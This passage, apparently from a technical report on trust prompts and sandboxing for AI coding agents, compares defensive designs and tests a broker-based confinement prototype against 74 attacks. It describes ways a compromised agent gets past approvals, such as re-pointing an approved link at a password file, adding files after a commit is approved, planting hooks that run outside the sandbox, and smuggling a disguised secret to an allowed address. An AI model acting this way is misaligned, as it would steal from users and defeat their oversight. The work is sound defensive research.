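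The tool must also tie each approval to the actual files involved. In Commey's early version, a reviewer could approve reading a harmless file through a link, and the agent could then point the link at a file of passwords. The approval still applied because it covered only the text of the request. Similarly, after a reviewer approved a commit, the agent could add another file before making it. Commey fixed both flaws by tying each approval to the actual file and the state of the repository. For a project hook, that means checking the script itself when the hook runs.

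### Administrator policy

A company can answer many of these questions before its staff see them. Claude Code's administrator settings can block project hooks and MCP servers, and they override even command-line options. According to Anthropic, an administrator can also make Claude Code ignore permission rules set by users and projects.

Other makers offer parts of this. In July, GitHub (2026) announced centrally managed Copilot settings for VS Code, delivered through device management or, on machines without it, through a file. IBM's *Group policies* includes a policy that turns off Bob's automatic approval for chosen kinds of action, such as editing files and running commands.

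Policy suits headless runs because the operator can install it before any job starts. It also keeps the number of prompts low and prevents a project from changing the decision. But somebody has to maintain the approved list, and a mistake that makes the policy too permissive affects every machine.

Company policy can also load too late to apply to the first session. Claude Code can fetch administrator settings from Anthropic's servers, but by default it doesn't wait for them at startup, so a session on a new machine with no stored copy could begin without them. A separate setting makes Claude Code wait and exit if it can't fetch them. Companies that rely on the policy to block project hooks should use that setting or install the rules on the machine itself.

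Job applicants and freelancers often use their own computers, where no company sets the rules. Adversa AI points out that individuals can install the same kind of settings file themselves. This works well for developers who already understand the danger.

### Reducing the cost of a wrong yes

Fake recruiters succeeded because their victims had a reason to run the code. In such cases, the most useful protection is running the code in an environment that contains nothing worth stealing.

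Anthropic's hosted cloud sessions limit what a malicious hook can reach. Each session runs in its own virtual machine with limited network access, and the user's GitHub credentials never enter that machine. According to Anthropic, the machine holds a short-lived credential for that session only, and a service outside it attaches the real one to GitHub requests. A malicious hook could still misuse the session's access, for example by changing a branch that the session may update, so the user has to review the result before running it elsewhere.

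VS Code automatically trusts GitHub's hosted development environments and any running container the user attaches to. Microsoft reasons that users should already have a high level of trust in these managed environments. This is sensible for a machine the user can discard, but less so for a container that shares the user's home directory or access keys, because a malicious project inside can read them.

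Development containers need particular care because the project defines its own container and can specify a setup command that runs on the user's machine before the container exists. A tool must therefore get the trust decision before it starts preparing the container. Anyone who chooses a development container for safety should first read its configuration, or build it on a disposable machine.

Local sandboxes are more convenient but usually cover less. GitHub (2026) reported in April that VS Code could run local MCP servers with limited access to files and the network, but only on macOS and Linux. IBM offers several sandbox profiles for Bob Shell and recommends the strictest, which blocks the network, for potentially dangerous code. Any sandbox has to start before the project's programs do, and in Gemini CLI's headless flaw it started too late.

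#### A stricter form of confinement

Commey measured which attacks a much stricter sandbox stops and how much ordinary work it prevents. For these tests, Commey assumed that an attacker already controlled the agent and could have planted files in the project.

In Commey's design, the agent has no direct access to project files, other programs or the network. It sends each request to a broker, a separate program that works out exactly which file, program or address the request would reach. The broker checks that target against a policy, sometimes asks a person, and then acts on that target only. Programs the broker starts run in a sandbox built from the same policy.

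| Protection | Attacks that succeeded, of 74 | Ordinary operations completed, of 46 | Longer workflows completed, of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 46 | 7 |
| A list of allowed tools | 66 | 46 | 7 |
| The list and a typical command sandbox | 56 | 46 | 7 |
| Commey's design | 2 | 43 | 4 |

Commey's design blocked 58 attacks and held another 14 for a person to review. In the two that succeeded, the agent disguised a secret and sent it to an address that the policy allowed. The 46 ordinary operations needed eight approvals, and three failed: creating an isolated Python environment, running a build that started other programs, and making one form of Git commit. Developers do all three routinely, so the success rate of 43 out of 46 understates the loss.

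The results come from a prototype on one Mac with one small Python project. Commey wrote both the attacks and the defense, used scripts in place of a real agent, and simulated a reviewer who approved everything during ordinary work. The comparison between rows is more informative than the exact counts.

Eight of the attacks planted a file, such as an editor task or an agent hook, for the developer's own tools to run later. All eight got past the typical command sandbox because the planted file ran outside it. Commey's design blocked three and held the other five for review, so it can stop an agent from making a safe project dangerous to open next time.

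Confinement of this kind does not cover files already in the project that the developer's tools run automatically. If an editor or harness outside the sandbox starts a project's hook, the broker never receives a request. Confinement therefore complements the trust decision but can't replace it.

The broker overrides 14 Git settings, but no fixed list can cover every filter, because a repository can choose its own names for some of them. In the tests, the sandbox stopped these filters, but when Commey removed it, a filter defined by the repository ran. A tool that has to run Git before the trust decision therefore needs both the overrides and a sandbox.

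### The designs side by side

Most of these designs address different criteria, so a tool can combine them.

| Design | Criteria it can help meet | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Single folder prompt | Order, independence, few prompts | One answer covers unseen commands and later changes |
| Restricted mode at the start | Order, independence, few prompts, headless runs | People who need to run the project will leave it |
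| Prompt that lists what will start | Disclosure | The project chooses the names, and the list may miss a route |
| Separate approval for servers and hooks | Disclosure, damage | Other routes can still start code |
| Content-bound approval | Changes | More prompts, and no protection from code downloaded later |
| Dangerous settings barred from projects | Independence, few prompts | The list will be incomplete and will break some shared setups |
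| Administrator policy | Independence, few prompts, headless runs | It has to be in force before the first session |
| Disposable environment without credentials | Damage | Setup steps may still run on the user's own machine |

The best combination depends on why someone opens the project. A person who only wants to read a stranger's code needs little more than restricted mode. An applicant who has to run the code should also use a disposable machine, because the trust decision no longer protects them once they approve the project. Someone who opens the same company repository every day has already left restricted mode and gains more from content-bound approval and limited credentials.

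It seems reasonable for a tool to open new folders in restricted mode and ask about trust only when the user needs a feature that requires it. The prompt could list every program that will start and let the user refuse the programs while trusting the folder. The approval could cover only what the prompt showed. In a headless run with no saved answer, the tool would stay in restricted mode. Each of these features already exists in some product, but none of the tools compared here has them all.

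### Testing the order

All of these designs depend on the tool doing things in the order its makers intended. Vendors can test this by watching what the tool does while the trust prompt is open. With this test, SonarSource found Git commands running before the user had answered, and Check Point found network requests.

A useful test needs a disposable machine, dummy credentials and projects whose settings contain harmless markers. Commey's tests used unique strings as secrets and local services that recorded every request. If one of the strings turned up in a log, it was clear where it had come from. A vendor can use the same method at startup:

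1. Start the tool in a new project and leave the prompt unanswered. Record every process with its parent, every network request and every settings file that the tool reads.
2. Decline, and keep recording to make sure that nothing from the project starts afterwards.
3. Repeat the test, but accept. Compare the programs that start with those the prompt listed.
4. Change the startup files and open the project again, to see whether the tool asks about the change.
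5. Run the tool headlessly in a folder with no saved answer, and compare the result with the documented rule.

The three kinds of record reveal different mistakes. The process log would have shown the MCP servers that Claude Code started before the trust decision and the Git flaws in several agents. The network log would have shown requests that sent the user's key to an address set by the project. Reading a settings file before the user answers the trust prompt may be harmless, but developers can use the log of file reads to see which values could have influenced later steps.

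The test should also fail if the prompt doesn't appear. In early 2026, a project's settings could suppress Claude Code's trust dialog without starting any of the project's programs, so a process log alone might not have shown the problem. The test projects should include nested repositories and Git worktrees, because the tool has to identify them correctly to find the right saved trust decision.

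A test may report no problems because it is broken. Commey first confirmed that all 74 attacks worked with no defenses in place. If the test equipment failed during a trial, Commey counted the trial as invalid rather than as a success for the defense. A vendor can similarly run its startup test on an old version with a known flaw. If the test misses that flaw, a clean result on the new version can't be trusted.

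Vendors also need to test that their protections don't break ordinary work. One of Commey's Git overrides, meant to disable external programs for comparing files, broke every normal comparison. The first tests missed this because they used only Git's summary of changes. Users who hit such a fault may turn the protection off.

The vendor should run the test before each release, on every operating system the tool supports and with both old and new versions of Git. If the log includes a process that ran before the user answered the trust prompt, and that process didn't run at that stage in the previous release, the vendor should hold the release until a developer has explained why the process ran.
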